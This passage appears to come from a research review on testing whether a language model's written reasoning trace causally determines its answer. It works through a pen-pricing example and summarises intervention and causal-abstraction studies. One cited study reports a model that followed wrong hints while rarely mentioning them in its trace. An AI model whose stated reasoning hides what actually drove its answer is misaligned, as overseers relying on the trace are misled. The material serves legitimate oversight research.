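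A researcher who drew the graph by hiding steps, using attention suppression or the measure that Liu and colleagues use, can test it by changing values. Hiding a step shows at most that the step matters, while changing a value should produce a specific new value later, which is much less likely to happen by accident. An attribution graph leaves even more to test because its arrows assume fixed attention, and attention can change when the researcher edits the trace and lets the model run normally.

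### Testing one arrow at a time

The text graph of the pen problem and graph A both contain the arrow 1→2. To test this arrow, a researcher changes "12 pens" to "10 pens" in step 1, deletes the rest of the trace and lets the model continue. If the model computes according to the written steps, it will write that 10 pens cost £20 and then that the customer pays £15.

Graph B has no arrow from step 1 to step 2, so the cost should stay at £24. But it has an arrow from step 1 to the answer, so the answer should change, although the arrows don't determine the new amount. If the model had instead worked out the answer while reading the question, it would answer £19 even if step 2 changed to £20.

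| How the model computes | Cost in step 2 | Answer in step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the text graph and A | £20 | £15 |
| As in B | £24 | Changes, but not to a predictable amount |
| Directly from the question | £20 or £24 | £19 |

This edit tests a whole chain, so the new answer doesn't show whether step 1 affected it directly or through step 2. To find out, the researcher changes the pen count again but keeps steps 2 and 3 as they were, and has the model write only step 4. According to the text graph, the answer should now be £19. A different answer would be evidence for the direct arrow 1→4, which B and C contain. To test the arrow 3→4 separately, the researcher changes the discount in step 3 to £3. A model that uses this step should answer £21, while one that takes the discount from the question should still answer £19.

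The test also needs control pairs, which are steps that neither graph joins. For example, neither the text graph nor A has an arrow from step 2 to step 3, so changing £24 to £20 should leave the discount at £5. The steps in a control pair should be as far apart in the trace as those in a joined pair. If the later step changes as often in control pairs as in joined pairs, the edits are probably disturbing the model in general.

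The edited trace contradicts the question, because three boxes of 4 pens don't make 10. A model may correct the error and answer £19, which would look as if it had worked directly from the question. Changing the question to match the edit would not help, since working from either the question or the trace would then give £15. The researcher can look for written corrections and also try the opposite edit, which changes the question and keeps the first three steps. If the question now mentions two boxes, a model that follows the trace should still answer £19, and one that works from the question should answer £11.

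Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran a very similar test on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model they had trained to write out long multiplication digit by digit. They replaced one number in the working, deleted everything after it, and compared the model's continuation with what the new number should produce. In 8493 × 7, they changed a carried 2 to a 4, and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the altered carry requires.

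Edits failed most often because the model took a shortcut. In 7967 × 1000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit but not the product. The model seems to copy a number when it multiplies by 1, instead of assembling the product from the digits it has just written. A text graph would have arrows from those digits to the product, but this test shows that the computation lacks them.

The experiment is good evidence that written values can affect later ones, but its success rate is hard to interpret. It had no control pairs, and some edits changed the line stating the final result, where the model only had to copy the new number. The researchers had also trained the model to write in this format, so a model that reasons more freely might depend less on its written steps.

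Even a perfect result covers only the arrows tested and can't show that the trace mentions everything that affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) similarly treats findings of causal influence as "not a full validation of trace faithfulness".

### Routes through the trace and around it

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, test the trace as a whole. In a faithful trace, they argue, information should pass from the question to the trace and from there to the answer, with no direct route around the trace. They list three requirements:

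- The trace is sufficient if it determines the answer.
- It is complete if the question reveals nothing more about the answer once the trace is known.
- It is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer.

The four sentences of the pen problem are sufficient to give the answer whether or not the model used them, because the last line states £19. Only an intervention can show that they were necessary for the model to reach it.

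The researchers trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess at the answer. The guess was right 75% of the time. They then changed the guess either in the question or in the trace, and measured how far the model's prediction of the answer shifted in each case:

balance = (shift from the trace − shift from the question) / (shift from the trace + shift from the question)

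For example, shifts of 1.5 from the trace and 0.5 from the question give a balance of 0.5. The balance is positive when the trace has more influence and negative when the question does.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the balance became increasingly negative. The model followed wrong guesses more often but rarely mentioned them in its trace. Jia and colleagues tried four training methods that discourage the direct route, for example by blocking attention from the answer to the question during each update. With three of them, the balance stayed near or above zero. At zero, the question and the trace have equal influence, so these methods weakened the direct route but did not necessarily eliminate it.

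Jia and colleagues also wanted measures that don't need a planted hint. They checked these measures on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89% of its traces, compared with 54% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, so the measures were expected to rank Qwen3-8B as more faithful. Measures based on how sensitive the answer was to each token did so, but a measure of necessity, which compared the model's predictions with and without access to the trace, ranked the two models in the opposite order. With only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time, so this is a weak check on the measures that passed. The researchers call their measures "diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests".

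A whole-trace test can refute the use claim by showing that the model reached its answer without using the steps. It can't establish how the steps depend on each other, because a model that computes as in graph B would also pass.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

A researcher can also change an internal state without changing the text. Setting the state to zero is simple, but models rarely produce zero states, so any effect may come from how unusual the edit is. Hanna and colleagues recommend copying in a state from another input instead.

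In an interchange intervention, the researcher makes such a copy and compares the result with a prediction. The prediction requires a formula for each step as well as arrows. In the pen problem, the pen count is boxes times pens per box, the cost is the pen count times the price, and the answer is the cost minus the discount. The researcher runs the model on this problem and on a second one, with two boxes of 5 pens at £3 a pen and £1 off, then copies the state that supposedly holds the pen count from the second run into the first. The predicted answer is 10 × £2 − £5, or £15.

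If the state holds the price of a box, the result will be different. A box costs £15 in the second problem, so the model would answer 3 × £15 − £5, or £40. The swap can therefore distinguish two methods that give the same answers on ordinary questions.

The formulas are a causal abstraction of the model if every swap in the formulas has a matching swap in the model that gives the same result. In practice, researchers try a sample of swaps and report interchange-intervention accuracy, the percentage on which the formulas and the model agree.

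To make a swap, the researcher needs a map of which part of the internal state holds each value. A value may be spread over many neurons, so a common method trains the map to make the swaps succeed. A linear map, for example, can rotate the state so that the pen count has its own few coordinates. The test then needs swaps that weren't used in training.

### What an unrestricted map can do

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The most important condition is that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently complex map can use this information to choose a state that makes the network give whatever output the algorithm requires, so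 the network passes the test because of computation done by the map.

Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using the same kind of name-completion task as Mahale and small language models of up to 410 million parameters. A complex map reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's more closely but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

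A free node matching, which can make graph B identical to the text graph, causes a milder version of this problem.

### When many explanations pass

Even restricted maps can allow many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit in it, and they found 85 that reproduced its output perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also tested two different algorithms with interchange interventions. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to locate them in the network.

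As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so we can't predict from these experiments how many interpretations would fit one. The task also had only four basic inputs, far fewer than arithmetic problems offer, so there were few chances to expose a wrong interpretation.

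Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts and controls the model's behaviour. For a reasoning trace, whether they are acceptable depends on where they differ. If ten explanations place the pen count in different neurons but all have it pass through step 1, the claim that the model uses step 1 holds under all ten. If an eleventh passes the same tests but has the model get the answer directly from the question, that claim is in doubt.

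A swap may also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which defenders of interchange methods replied that an explanation based on such a pathway can still be useful for prediction and control. That reply is less helpful here, because the use claim is about what the model did when it wrote this trace, not what an edit can make it do.

### Patterns with little effect on the answer

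Latent reasoning models carry out intermediate steps in internal states, called latent thoughts, instead of in written sentences. Researchers had seen signs of reasoning in these states. In a model called Coconut, they seemed to represent several paths through a problem at first, and then only the right one. In another model, CODI, researchers could decode intermediate results of arithmetic from them.

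*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with a control that used learned, fixed tokens in place of latent thoughts. The control showed the same search pattern as Coconut, and its states matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. The patterns therefore can't be evidence for either model's special mechanism. The researchers then removed the latent thoughts and measured percent accuracy on two tasks, one of which required following links in a graph.

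| Model | Graph task, with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, altered training order | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On the graph task, where the search pattern was visible, most models did just as well without their latent thoughts. On arithmetic, most did much worse without them, so latent thoughts do sometimes affect the answer. The experiments used small models trained on one task at a time, and none of the models wrote a trace. Still, the results are a clear reason not to assume that a structure that looks like reasoning causes the answer.

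The results also suggest that a model can manage without a step that is still able to influence it, so removing the step may not reveal that influence. When Aswal and colleagues strongly amplified the most influential part of the thoughts, Coconut and the control changed their answers on the graph task significantly more often than when the researchers amplified random parts.

### Ruling out rival explanations

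*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several explanations may fit. The available data may be too limited to distinguish between them, in which case it helps to allow fewer kinds of explanation. Or the model may contain several pathways that can each produce the answer alone, in which case the researcher needs more targeted interventions.

A trace makes it easier to restrict the map, because each value appears at a specific point in the text. The researcher can require the pen count to be in the internal states at step 1, choose the layer in advance and allow only a linear map. With these restrictions, the test may miss a value that the model stores in a more complex way, so a failed test is weaker evidence against a match than a successful test is for one.

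Testing a map on new inputs can show that it has only learned its training examples. Sutter and colleagues' complex map did well on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low on names it had not seen in training, so testing it only on new sentences would have missed the failure. For the pen problem, the researcher should hold back some numbers from training as well as some wordings.

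If the model can get the discount from either the question or step 3, changing the value in one place is more informative than deleting it. The answer then shows which discount the model follows when the two differ. The model may still have used both when they agreed, so this result doesn't show which one it originally needed.

The researcher should also list the rival graphs in advance and choose edits for which they predict different answers. In the pen problem, changing 12 pens to 10 doesn't separate a model that prices each box at £8 from one that answers directly from the question, because both would ignore the new pen count and answer £19. Changing the £24 in step 2 to £20 would distinguish them. The first model should answer £15 if it takes the cost from step 2, while the second should still answer £19.
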